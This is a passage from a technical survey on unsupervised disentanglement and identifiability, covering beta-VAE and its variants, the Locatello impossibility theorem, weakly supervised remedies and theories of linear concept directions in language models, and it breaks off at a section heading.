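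This result is relevant because single neurons matched single latents. If the brain stored the same information in a rotated code, a linear predictor could still recover it from many neurons together, but the one-to-one match would disappear. The finding therefore suggests that axis-aligned codes are more than a convenience for engineers. It does not show that the brain learns by anything like the beta-VAE objective, since different learning rules can produce similar codes. It also covers only one category of image, which is unusually important to primates.

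A more basic problem with text is that a VAE may learn to ignore its latent code, z. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues, 2015) applied the VAE to sentences, using a decoder that produced one word at a time with access to the previous words. Such a decoder can predict the next word fairly well without z, so the information in z may not improve predictions enough to outweigh the training penalty for encoding it. Training then tends to push the latents towards pure noise, an outcome called posterior collapse.

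Bowman and colleagues countered this by raising the KL weight gradually from zero, which became the most common remedy. Lucas and colleagues tested such a schedule on digit images and found that the latents collapsed again once the weight reached 1, unless the model also learned its decoder's noise variance. Others kept the weight below 1 throughout. But beta-VAE relies on a weight above 1 to separate the factors, whereas a text VAE with a strong decoder may need a weight below 1 to use the code at all.

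FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE ease this conflict because they can penalize dependence between latents without penalizing information more heavily, but they don't remove it, since both still include the ordinary KL term. Text also lacks the pixel-by-pixel loss that gave position an advantage on dSprites. Changing a sentence's tense may alter one word, while changing its subject may alter twenty, but the number of altered words is a poor guide to which factors matter to a reader. Many factors of text are also discrete, like the shapes that Gaussian latents failed to capture.

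More recent work applies priors to the activations of trained language models. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) presents a method that encodes the difference between the activations of two texts that differ in several unknown concepts. It requires most entries of the resulting code to be zero, on the assumption that only a few concepts change between two related texts. The paper proves that, under further conditions, the concepts are identifiable up to reordering and rescaling. Unlike FactorVAE, the method does not need the concepts to be independent, so it can in principle handle a collection in which complaints are mostly in the past tense. However, it needs suitable pairs of texts, a form of supervision that beta-VAE was meant to avoid.

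## Why unlabelled data and independence are not enough

The total correlation penalty in FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE can rule out a plain rotation of non-Gaussian factors, because the rotated coordinates are dependent, but it can't rule out a rotation combined with a suitable nonlinear rescaling of each axis, which leaves the coordinates exactly independent. A neural decoder can undo both changes, so the images come out the same. Researchers in nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) have known about this problem since the 1990s. In their view, independence alone never identifies the true factors, and a learner also needs something such as a restriction on how factors produce data, or data that contain more information than a set of unrelated examples.

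### The impossibility theorem

The theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 applies to two or more independent factors with continuous values. For any such factors z, there are infinitely many invertible functions f with both of these properties:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z;
- every coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor (formally, ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero almost everywhere, for all i and j).

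The simplest case is two independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A 45-degree rotation gives the coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, whose squares also sum to z₁² + z₂². The rotation therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, but raising z₁ by 1 raises both new coordinates by 0.71.

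Other distributions need a detour through the Gaussian. For factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the steps are:

1. Replace each factor with the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian.
2. Rotate the result by 45 degrees.
3. Turn each rotated coordinate back into its percentile.

Suppose an object's size is at its 90th percentile and its position at its 50th. The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.82). If the size drops to its 10th percentile and the position stays the same, the result is (0.18, 0.18), so changing only the size changes both coordinates. Across the whole data set, the new coordinates are still independent, and each is still spread evenly between 0 and 1. A plain rotation of the same factors would turn their square into a diamond, where an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards the middle.

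For factors with any other continuous distribution, the procedure first converts each one to its percentile and converts back at the end. With more than two factors, any rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries works. Locatello and colleagues build an infinite family of reflections of the form I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector.

Let G be the process that turns z into an image. A second process could start from z′ = f(z), undo f, and then apply G. Since z′ and z have the same distribution, the two processes produce the same distribution of images. A code that separates the factors z must mix the factors z′, and a learner cannot tell from the images which set is the real one, however many it sees. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning, where methods such as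 nearest-neighbour classification approach the right answer as the data grow without limit.

The theorem does not cover discrete factors such as tense and sentiment, but the same problem arises with them in code C, which stores sentiment multiplied by tense. The theorem also assumes independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

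### The older result on nonlinear ICA

Classical ICA assumes that the observations are weighted sums of independent sources. If the mixing is invertible and at most one source is Gaussian, independence is enough to recover the sources up to order and scale, because a linear method cannot distort them nonlinearly. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that this guarantee fails when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) restates their finding that infinitely many solutions then have independent components.

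Independence is easy to achieve. A standard construction turns any two continuous measurements, however strongly related, into a code whose two coordinates are always independent and evenly spread. The first coordinate is the percentile of the first measurement, and the second is the percentile of the second measurement among cases with the same value of the first. The construction makes no reference to the factors behind the data. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier result and claim that their main novelty is explicitly constructing codes that mix every factor with every other.

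Both results concern arbitrary data-generating processes, so they don't rule out beta-VAE working on real data. Real processes have structure, and real learners favour some of the codes that fit over others. In their commentary, Locatello and colleagues accept that some models may naturally converge to the code that separates the true factors. But this requires the learner's biases to match the data. The linear beta-VAE, for example, favours perpendicular directions of unequal variance, which helps only if the factors happen to lie along such directions. Experiments are needed to test whether the biases of existing methods match existing data sets.

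### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, their name for Burgess and colleagues' schedule of rising capacity. They trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of method, six regularization strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets. All the models used the same network architecture and optimizer settings, and each had ten latents. The data sets were four standard image collections (dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB) and three harder variants of dSprites. One variant coloured the shapes at random, another added a noisy background, and the third put patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shapes.

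The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average. Objective and strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the random seed. On Cars3D, a lucky run at a poor strength often beat an unlucky run at a good one. No method came out consistently ahead. (The team fixed the six strengths in advance, so a particular method might have done better with others.)

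A user without labels therefore has to pick a good run from many bad ones. Locatello and colleagues tested whether reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO or the estimated total correlation, none of which need labels, could help. None was clearly related to the disentanglement scores.

They also tried choosing settings on labelled data and reusing them elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, they found the setting that scored best for one seed, used it to train a model with another seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The chosen setting won or tied in 80.7% of trials when the data set and measure stayed the same. The figure was 62.6% with a different measure, 59.3% with a different data set, and 54.9% with both different. Chance would give about 50%, so most of the advantage disappeared when the setting was transferred to a different data set, as a user without labels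 would need to do.

Kim and Mnih's comparison of beta-VAE with FactorVAE also relied on labels, since they reported each method at the strength that scored best.

The study also found a flaw in how the methods enforce independence. Most of the penalties act on codes that include the encoder's random noise, but people usually use the encoder's means as the representation. Stronger penalties generally lowered total correlation in the noisy codes but raised it in the means. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalizes the covariance of the means directly.

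Noise can easily hide dependence in this way. Suppose the means of two latents have variance 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise of variance 0.8 to each. The correlation between the noisy codes is only 0.16. If everything is Gaussian, their total correlation is 0.01 nats, compared with 0.51 for the means.

### Choosing a model without labels

A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight data sets and reached the same main conclusions. It also reported that the scores differ systematically, partly because they define disentanglement differently and partly because they estimate the relation between factors and code differently.

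Duan and colleagues, including several of beta-VAE's inventors, gave the most direct reply on model selection in 2019. They proposed choosing models by stability, trusting a run more if its latents resemble those of other runs. The idea has some appeal because there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors, so two runs are unlikely to learn the same mixture by chance. Locatello and colleagues' commentary mentions the proposal as worth exploring.

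Agreement between runs is still weaker evidence of disentanglement than it seems, because training may consistently favour the wrong axes for the data. If two factors lie diagonally to the directions of greatest and least variance, a linear beta-VAE will learn the same axes in every run, each mixing the two factors, and will pass a stability test.

However, Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of a data set were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. For dSprites, that is between about 70 and 3,700 images. This takes little labelling, but it still requires a list of the factors.

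### A variable that shifts the factors

Another remedy is to observe a variable that changes the distribution of the factors. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, call this an auxiliary variable, u, which can be a class label, a time index, or an earlier data point. Their model, iVAE, replaces the fixed prior p(z) with a conditional prior p(z|u). The latents are independent given u, but their distributions change with u.

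Suppose a recording of two independent Gaussian sources is divided into segments numbered by u. In one segment both sources have variance 1, so rotating them by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are also independent with variance 1. In the next segment the variances are 4 and 1, and the rotated coordinates each have variance 2.5, with covariance 1.5 and therefore correlation 0.6. Requiring independent coordinates in both segments rules out the rotated code. The function f in the impossibility theorem has to preserve only one distribution, but here it would have to preserve the distribution in every segment.

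The general proof requires that different factor values never produce the same noiseless observation, and that u changes the factors in enough different ways. If u controls k parameters for each of n factors, the data must contain nk + 1 values of u whose parameter changes are linearly independent. Five factors with varying means and variances would need 11 values. Khemakhem and colleagues then recover the factors up to a linear map applied to fixed functions of each one. Under extra smoothness conditions, the map reduces to a reordering when k is at least 2.

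An important exception is when the sources are Gaussian and only their means change between segments. The rotated coordinates then stay independent in every segment, so the sources can be identified only up to a linear transformation. Later theorems about next-token predictors leave a similar ambiguity.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on artificial recordings of 40 segments with 1,000 samples each. They made the recordings by mixing five sources with a neural network. iVAE recovered the sources with an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a beta-VAE and a beta-TCVAE all failed to recover them. The data met the theorem's assumptions, so the test mainly shows that ordinary training can find the solution when one exists.

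Applying this to language is harder. Text consists of discrete tokens, although a model's activations are continuous. The published paper claimed that the theorem also held for discrete observations, but the team later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible in the discrete case. A document's date or genre could serve as u. With genre, for example, the factors would have to be independent within each genre, and they are not if complaints in every genre tend to be about the past.

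### Pairs that differ in a few factors

The auxiliary variable gives the learner information about each example. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) instead uses pairs of images that share some factors, but the learner isn't given which ones. Its motivating example is two nearby frames from a video of a robot arm, where only some of the joints will have moved.

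In their model, nature draws d independent factors for the first image. It then picks a random set S of factors to keep, redraws the other k, and produces the second image from the result. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a known and constant k, continuous factors, and a smooth invertible process from factors to images. It also requires that, for every factor, two random draws of S have some chance of sharing that factor and no other. Under these conditions, any model of the same form that reproduces the distribution of pairs recovers the factors up to reordering and an invertible function of each one. The proof has four steps:

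1. Any acceptable code must show the same pattern as the factors. In almost every pair, d − k of its coordinates keep their values and the other k change.
2. Any code that fits the data is a smooth invertible function of the true factors, because both determine the image. It remains to find out what that function can mix.
3. Take only the pairs that share one particular set S. A coordinate that keeps its value in all of them cannot depend on a redrawn factor. The code therefore splits into a block for the shared factors and a block for the redrawn ones, though factors may still mix within a block.
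4. Now let S vary. Where two shared sets have a single factor in common, their blocks have a single coordinate in common, and that coordinate can depend only on that factor.

For example, suppose the factors are size, horizontal position and vertical position, and one of them is redrawn in each pair. Suppose also that coordinates a and b stay constant when the horizontal position changes, and a and c stay constant when the vertical position changes. Then a depends on neither position, so it must encode size.

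The same reasoning rules out the codes that independence could not rule out. If only z₁ changes, both coordinates of the rotated Gaussian code change, which breaks the rule in step 1. Code C fails in the same way, because a change of tense changes both of its coordinates. The condition on S also matters, because if the two positions always changed together, no overlap between shared sets would isolate either one, and the theorem could not guarantee that the code separates them.

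In practice k is unknown and may vary between pairs. The team's main method, Ada-GVAE, estimates the shared factors afresh for every pair:

1. Encode both images, and for each latent compute the KL divergence between the two posteriors.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence. With divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 4.1, the threshold is 2.1, and the method treats the first two latents as shared.
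3. Replace the two posteriors of each shared latent with their average, so that the latent can carry only one value for both images.
4. Decode both images and apply the beta-VAE loss to each.

The researchers compared this method with 9,000 unsupervised models on five data sets, using pairs in which a random number of factors differed. The median DCI disentanglement scores on three of the data sets were as follows.

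| Method | dSprites | Cars3D | SmallNORB |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 18.6% | 22.5% | 28.0% |
| FactorVAE | 25.6% | 24.5% | 32.7% |
| beta-TCVAE | 30.4% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| Ada-GVAE | 47.9% | 54.0% | 33.8% |

Ada-GVAE usually worked best with β = 1, the setting of an ordinary VAE. The information in the pairs apparently made a higher β unnecessary. The reconstruction loss on pairs also correlated with the disentanglement scores, so a user could select good models without labels. This is an advance on the 2019 study, where no signal worked for selecting models without labels.

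Even so, the medians are at best about half the maximum, and on SmallNORB there was almost no gain over FactorVAE. The experiments also favoured the method, because the researchers made the pairs by redrawing known factors independently, which closely follows the theorem's model. Results were better when fewer factors changed. An earlier method, GVAE, generally did better when it was told which factor had changed, if only one had. It did worse when it was told about only one of several changed factors.

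### Time as a source of pairs

Neighbouring video frames provide pairs without any labelling, but these pairs are useful only if the natural changes between frames have a suitable distribution. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in YouTube and driving videos. Most changes were small and a few were very large. Such a distribution is called sparse, and it is far from Gaussian.

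Sparse changes reveal the axes because a change of a given length has the highest log probability when only one coordinate moves. Under a Laplace distribution, log probability falls in proportion to the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. If one factor moves by 1, that sum is 1 in the correct code but 1.41 in a code rotated by 45 degrees, where two coordinates each move by 0.71. Under a Gaussian, log probability depends on the sum of squares, which is 1 in both codes, so the rotation makes no difference.

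Klindt and colleagues proved that a model with the correct sparse distribution for changes in the factors recovers the factors up to order and sign. They assume that the factors in any single frame are Gaussian and that the changes between neighbouring frames follow a generalized Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−λ|Δ|^α) and α below 2. Any alternative code must preserve both the Gaussian distribution of single frames and the joint distribution of neighbouring frames, so it must also preserve lengths and distances. Only rotations and reflections do that, and of these only reordering and sign flips also preserve the distribution of the sparse changes.

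Their method, SlowVAE, adds a term to the VAE objective that compares each frame's posterior with a Laplace distribution centred on the previous frame's code. It often outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks, but the team lists several ways practice departs from the theorem. Some factors are categories or angles, the model usually has more latents than there are factors, and real factors may depend on each other. In the videos, for instance, an object's movement typically changed both its position and its apparent size. Struckmeier, Tiwari and Kyrki (2020), in *Autoencoding Slow Representations for Semi-supervised Data Efficient Regression*, compared several penalties that favour slow change, including SlowVAE's, and found that none was always best. However, they measured performance on later regression tasks, not disentanglement.

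Klindt and colleagues call learning from unlabelled video unsupervised. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which assumes that examples are drawn independently. Shuffling the frames of a video would destroy the information that SlowVAE relies on, and the theorem would apply again.

### Sparse mechanisms and causes

A learner can also look for sparsity in the relations between variables. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2022), Lachapelle and colleagues assumed that each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions, and trained a model to learn the factors together with a sparse graph of those dependencies. Suppose an agent can push an object sideways without changing its size. The push affects one coordinate in the correct code but two in a code that mixes position with size, which adds an arrow to the graph. Preferring fewer arrows therefore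 favours the correct code, provided the true graph has enough distinct connections to tell the factors apart.

This is close to causal representation learning, which tries to recover the factors and the causal relations between them. Locatello and colleagues describe the second image in each of their pairs as coming from the same causal process after an intervention, meaning an outside change to a few of the factors. They appeal to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that changing one part of a causal process leaves the other parts as they were.

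But the factors in their model do not influence each other. In Joshi and colleagues' electrical circuit, warming a resistor changes its resistance and therefore the voltage, so one intervention alters three of the four measured quantities. A method that assumes few values change would treat this as a large change, while one that assumes few mechanisms change could still attribute it to a single cause.

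Recovering independent sources can also help to establish which variable causes another. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ depends only on its own random disturbance, while x₂ depends on both x₁ and its own disturbance. Khemakhem and colleagues explain that iVAE can be used to estimate both disturbances, which then makes it possible to test which variable depends on which disturbance. They applied this method to brain scans of the hippocampus. The estimated network contained two anatomically impossible links, both of which corresponded to indirect effects.

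### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added more conditions under which recovery is possible, but the basic limit still holds. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* (2026) presents a new way to minimize total correlation, but states that identifiability "cannot always be guaranteed" because unconstrained mixing allows infinitely many solutions. *PDGMM-VAE* (2026) reviews the main ways around this problem, including auxiliary variables and sparsity. It also cites results that need no extra variable because they restrict the class of mixing functions, with linear ICA as the extreme case. Using these results requires knowing or assuming that the real mixing process belongs to the restricted class.

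*Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025) starts from two views of the same underlying factors. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) learns one function for each view so that the outputs correlate as strongly as possible. The paper proves that nonlinear CCA recovers the factors up to an affine map when their distribution belongs to a certain family. This result is weaker than the one Locatello and colleagues prove for pairs, but it would be enough for a linear probe.

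## The case that next-token prediction already separates factors

In text, every context is paired with the token that follows it. Some researchers argue that learning to predict that token is enough to give each concept its own direction in the model's representations, without labels or a penalty on dependence between concepts. They support this claim with theorems about a model's last layer and experiments on artificial sequences with known factors.

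### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea began with word vectors, which are learned lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". Gender then has its own direction, and roughly the same step along it leads from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes this as the first evidence that relations of meaning and grammar can form linear patterns.

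The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea to whole language models, holding that each high-level concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch formalized it in 2023, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their version for concepts with two values. In this version, a direction represents a concept only if adding it to the vector for the context raises the probability that the concept is present.

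People use the name for several claims. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, list three:

- texts that differ in one concept have activations that differ in one direction;
- adding that difference to an activation changes the concept in the output;
- a linear probe can read the concept.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. This matters for disentanglement because, if two codes count as the same whenever an invertible linear map connects them, code A (tense and sentiment on separate coordinates) is the same as code B (its rotated version). Code A is also the same as a code in which the tense and sentiment directions are almost parallel, which would be awkward to steer.

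### Why the softmax turns concepts into directions

A language model converts the final activation h(x) for a context x into probabilities with the softmax function. Each token y has a learned vector w(y), and

p(y|x) = exp(h(x)·w(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is therefore h(x)·(w(y₁) − w(y₂)), which is linear in h(x).

Suppose the next word must be "loved", "hated", "love" or "hate". In the first context below, the past tense has probability 0.8, positive sentiment has probability 0.9, and tense and sentiment are independent. The second context is about someone who used to dislike a band but now likes it, so past-tense verbs tend to be negative and present-tense verbs positive.

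| Next word | Token vector | Probability, first context | Probability, second context |
|---|---|---|---|
| loved | (½, ½) | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| hated | (½, −½) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| love | (−½, ½) | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| hate | (−½, −½) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For the first context, the activation (log 4, log 9) gives exactly the right probabilities. Its coordinates are the log-odds of past against present and of positive against negative. Two numbers are enough because independent probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. "Loved" minus "hated" and "love" minus "hate" both equal (0, 1), as in the king and queen example.

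No activation of this kind works for the second context. With these token vectors, the probability ratio of "loved" to "hated" must equal that of "love" to "hate", but the true ratios are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. The model needs a third number to record whether tense and sentiment agree, which is the product that code C stores. In general, m binary concepts need 2^m − 1 numbers if they can depend on each other in every possible way, but only m if they are independent given the context. For 20 concepts, the two counts are 1,048,575 and 20.

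In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) studied a general model of this kind, in which a context fixes some binary concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. Every combination of concepts has its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept. The paper gives two reasons to expect linear structure.

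The first applies to contexts that leave a concept such as gender open. Suppose the model's log-odds for gender are the same in all these contexts, whatever the other concepts are. Then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same dot product with every such context vector, so the two differences are identical within the space those vectors span. The premise holds if all the concepts are independent in the training data, but Jiang and colleagues admit that it is too strict for language in general.

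Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, supports part of this premise. He studied linear models with fixed context vectors and showed that, within a subspace set by the data, gradient descent makes the differences between logits (the scores h(x)·w(y)) match the true log-odds of the tokens that can follow. Models may therefore learn the right log-odds, but whether those log-odds stay the same across contexts depends on the language.

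The second reason applies to contexts that determine the concept. In these contexts the wrong token should have probability zero, and a softmax probability can approach zero only if the gap between the two logits keeps growing. The difference between the two token vectors must therefore separate contexts that determine the concept one way from those that determine it the other way. Gradient descent converges towards the direction that separates them by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and not on the other concepts, so "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" end up parallel. The proof assumes a simplified loss, fixed context vectors and only two contexts, each of which specifies a single concept.

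In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear structure even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random, which the first reason alone cannot explain. Their model has no transformer, only a separate vector for each context and each token, so the structure must come from the objective and the optimiser.

### A theorem about the last layer

Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that the next token reveals every concept. They call the concepts c and let them depend on each other in any way. A configuration gives each concept a value, such as "past, positive". The concepts produce both the context x and the next token y, and once c is known, the context gives no further information about the token.

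1. For any configuration that remains possible given x and y, Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) = p(c|x)·p(y|c) / p(c|x, y).
2. Take logarithms and average over configurations, weighting each by p(c|y). Then log p(y|x) is the sum of Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) and a constant for the token, minus a remainder, which is the average of log p(c|x, y).
3. In a perfectly trained model, log p(y|x) also equals h(x)·w(y) − log Z(x). Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes Z(x), which is the same for every token.
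4. Repeat this for as many tokens as the activation has dimensions, and solve the resulting linear equations for h(x).

The solution is

h(x) = A·[log p(c_i|x)]_i + b − (remainder term),

where the square brackets stand for the list of log probabilities of all configurations. The final activation is thus, apart from the remainder, a linear function of what an ideal reader would believe about the concepts after reading the context.

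Step 4 requires the diversity condition. If the activation has d dimensions, there must be d + 1 tokens, including y₀, such that subtracting y₀'s vector from each of the other d vectors gives d linearly independent differences. This condition comes from work on nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables, and here the next token serves as the auxiliary variable. The condition is easy to meet when the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) that token vectors will almost certainly meet it if they are randomly initialised and then trained.

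### What the unknown matrix leaves mixed

The matrix A combines the differences in the configurations' probabilities from token to token with the model's token vectors. Training does not fully determine these vectors, since changes to them can cancel the effect of any invertible matrix applied to the model's activations.

Each row of differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) sums to zero, so A ignores anything that adds the same amount to all the log probabilities. If binary concepts are also independent given the context, the formula therefore simplifies, leaving aside the remainder, to

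h(x) = a₁λ₁(x) + a₂λ₂(x) + … + b,

where λ_k(x) is the log-odds of concept k and a_k is a direction. This is the best case for the linear representation hypothesis, because every concept has its own direction and varies along it with the strength of the evidence. But the directions need not line up with the coordinates or be perpendicular. The theorem allows code B as readily as code A, along with much more skewed codes. A linear probe can undo the mixing if it has labels, but without labels A remains unknown.

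The theorem also holds if someone describes the four words by tense and agreement instead of tense and sentiment. Only the short formula, which depends on independence given the context, makes one description better than another.

Liu and colleagues try to derive separate directions from near certainty instead. They show that if the context almost settles every concept, the joint distribution over concepts is close in KL divergence to the product of the separate distributions. They then replace the logarithm of the joint distribution with the sum of the separate logarithms. That step doesn't follow in general, because KL divergence weights each configuration by its probability, so it can be small even when the logarithm for a rare configuration is far off. Suppose "past, positive" has probability 0.997 and the other three configurations have 0.001 each. The KL divergence from the product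 is only about 0.005 nats, but the product gives "present, negative" a probability of 0.000004 instead of 0.001, an error of 5.5 nats in the logarithm. Near certainty can therefore leave a large component for agreement in the activation, and independence is still necessary.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma's result compares two models with each other instead of comparing a model with the true concepts. If two models give identical predictions and both meet the diversity condition, their log ratios must agree for every token, so h(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)) is the same in both. Solving for one model's final activation in terms of the other's gives an invertible linear map, which beta-VAE does not guarantee. Two such models could have codes A and B as their final activations, but not A and C, because no linear map connects A and C.

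Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues used the same kind of comparison in 2024 to study linear properties such as parallel differences. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that, under certain conditions, each of these properties holds either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. A researcher who finds a parallel pattern in one trained model should then find it in any other model with the same output distribution. However, Liu and colleagues note that such results do not connect activations to the variables that generated the text. Their own theorem makes that connection, but it needs stronger assumptions.

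The same freedom affects angles. Jiang and colleagues point out that the standard training objective does not determine the ordinary dot product between activations, so it is surprising that perpendicular directions often seem meaningful. They argue that gradient descent tends to give independent concepts nearly perpendicular directions. Park and colleagues introduce a new measure of angle, the causal inner product, which places contexts and tokens in a common space without changing the model's predictions.

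### Whether the theorem's conditions hold

The remainder is the main difficulty. If a token identifies the whole configuration, as Jiang and colleagues assume, the remainder is log 1, which is zero. But most tokens reveal far less. The word "the" is compatible with almost any tense or sentiment, so its average includes many configurations that the context has nearly ruled out, and the logarithms of their probabilities are large negative numbers.

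Liu and colleagues control the remainder with two further conditions. The first requires the distributions p(c|y) to differ very little between the chosen tokens, and the second limits how much the choice of token changes log p(c|x, y). Let ε be the probability, given the context and token, that the configuration is not the most likely one. As ε approaches zero, the first condition requires the total variation distance between the p(c|y) distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences) to shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. But the main term depends on the same differences between tokens, so this condition shrinks it as well. The proof bounds the remainder but doesn't show that it is small relative to the main term.

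The paper's check on real models is weak too. Liu and colleagues trained 27 probes on pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as male and female or singular and plural. They scaled the 27 outputs to add up to 1 and used them as a stand-in for the distribution over concepts. The distances were between 0 and 0.29, and multiplying them by |log ε| gave at most 0.09, which the team considers negligible. But the theorem needs ε to be near zero, and their stand-in for it was 0.75. The products are small largely because |log 0.75| is small. With the same distances and ε at 0.01, the largest product would be 1.35.

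They also ran simulations with binary concepts connected by random causal graphs. They trained a model to predict a hidden part of each observation from the rest, then used a linear classifier to read the concepts from the model's representation. Adding observed variables, which reduced uncertainty about the concepts, made the classifier more accurate. This agrees with the theorem's general prediction, though linear readability is a weaker property than the exact formula.

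The theorem is also limited to the last layer. Researchers often find concept directions in the middle layers, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that some of these directions weaken or change before the output. Later layers can transform middle-layer activations nonlinearly, so the softmax argument does not restrict their form in the same way.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

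A direct test needs data whose factors are known but not visible in the tokens. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test around belief states. In a simple example, a process moves at random between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and must work out how likely each state is. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. They add up to 1, so the belief state is a point in a two-dimensional triangle, and each new symbol moves it.

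In 2024 Shai and other colleagues reported that the arrangement of these points appears in the residual stream of transformers trained on such sequences. The new study is about what happens when several processes run at once. The model might track each process separately or track every combination of their states.

The data came from five processes. Three had three hidden states each and emitted one of three symbols. The other two emitted one of four symbols, and an observer's beliefs about the state of either one were points in a disc. No model with finitely many hidden states reproduces these two exactly, but a simulation with one quantum bit does. At each step the program combined the five symbols into one token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens, or 433 with the marker for the start of a sequence. The model received each token as a single number, such as 347, with nothing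 to indicate that it had five parts.

Each of the five processes has a three-dimensional state space. A joint code has to cover all the combinations of states, so it needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored code needs two dimensions per process, or 10 in total, and loses no information when the processes are independent given the tokens. Shai and colleagues predict that transformers are biased toward learning the factored code, which they call the factored world hypothesis. In a factored code, each factor has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. This is a stricter requirement than each factor having a direction that a probe can read.

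In one experiment, a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of width 120 was trained only to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations. Early in training, that number fell below the 10 predicted for a factored code, then settled at about 11. The prediction for a joint code was 135. Linear regression from the activations also recovered the belief geometry of all five processes.

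A width of 120 is too small for the full joint code, so this model could not have used it. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained models of width 480, which were more than wide enough for it, and they also learned factored representations. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

The softmax may account for part of this. With independent processes, the log probability of a token is the sum of five log probabilities, one for each hidden symbol. Three of these need two numbers each and two need three, so 12 dimensions are enough for exact predictions, and a joint code would have given the last layer no advantage. The evidence from the input side is more striking, because after training the matrix that assigns each token its initial vector had only about 12 important directions. These grouped the tokens by their hidden symbols, which the model had learned from patterns in the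 sequences. A matrix that memorised 432 unrelated tokens could have used all 120 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues' theorem concerns the logarithms of probabilities, while Shai and colleagues fitted the beliefs themselves. The experiment cannot show whether activations represent probabilities or their logarithms, because the chance of any given symbol in the three-state processes always lies between 0.26 and 0.48, and over that range a logarithm is almost a straight line.

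The team tested whether the factors occupied perpendicular subspaces by varying the symbols of one process while holding those of the other four fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting and used PCA to find the dimensions in which the remaining activations varied. After training, the subspaces for the five processes had a total of 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they must overlap slightly.

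Counting dimensions does not show whether subspaces are perpendicular, since two lines ten degrees apart still span two dimensions. A second measure, based on the angles between subspaces, ran from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (fully overlapping). During training it dropped sharply for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two leading dimensions of each subspace. The processes were therefore separate in the dimensions that carried most of the belief geometry, but overlapped somewhat in the weaker ones.

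### What happens when factoring loses information

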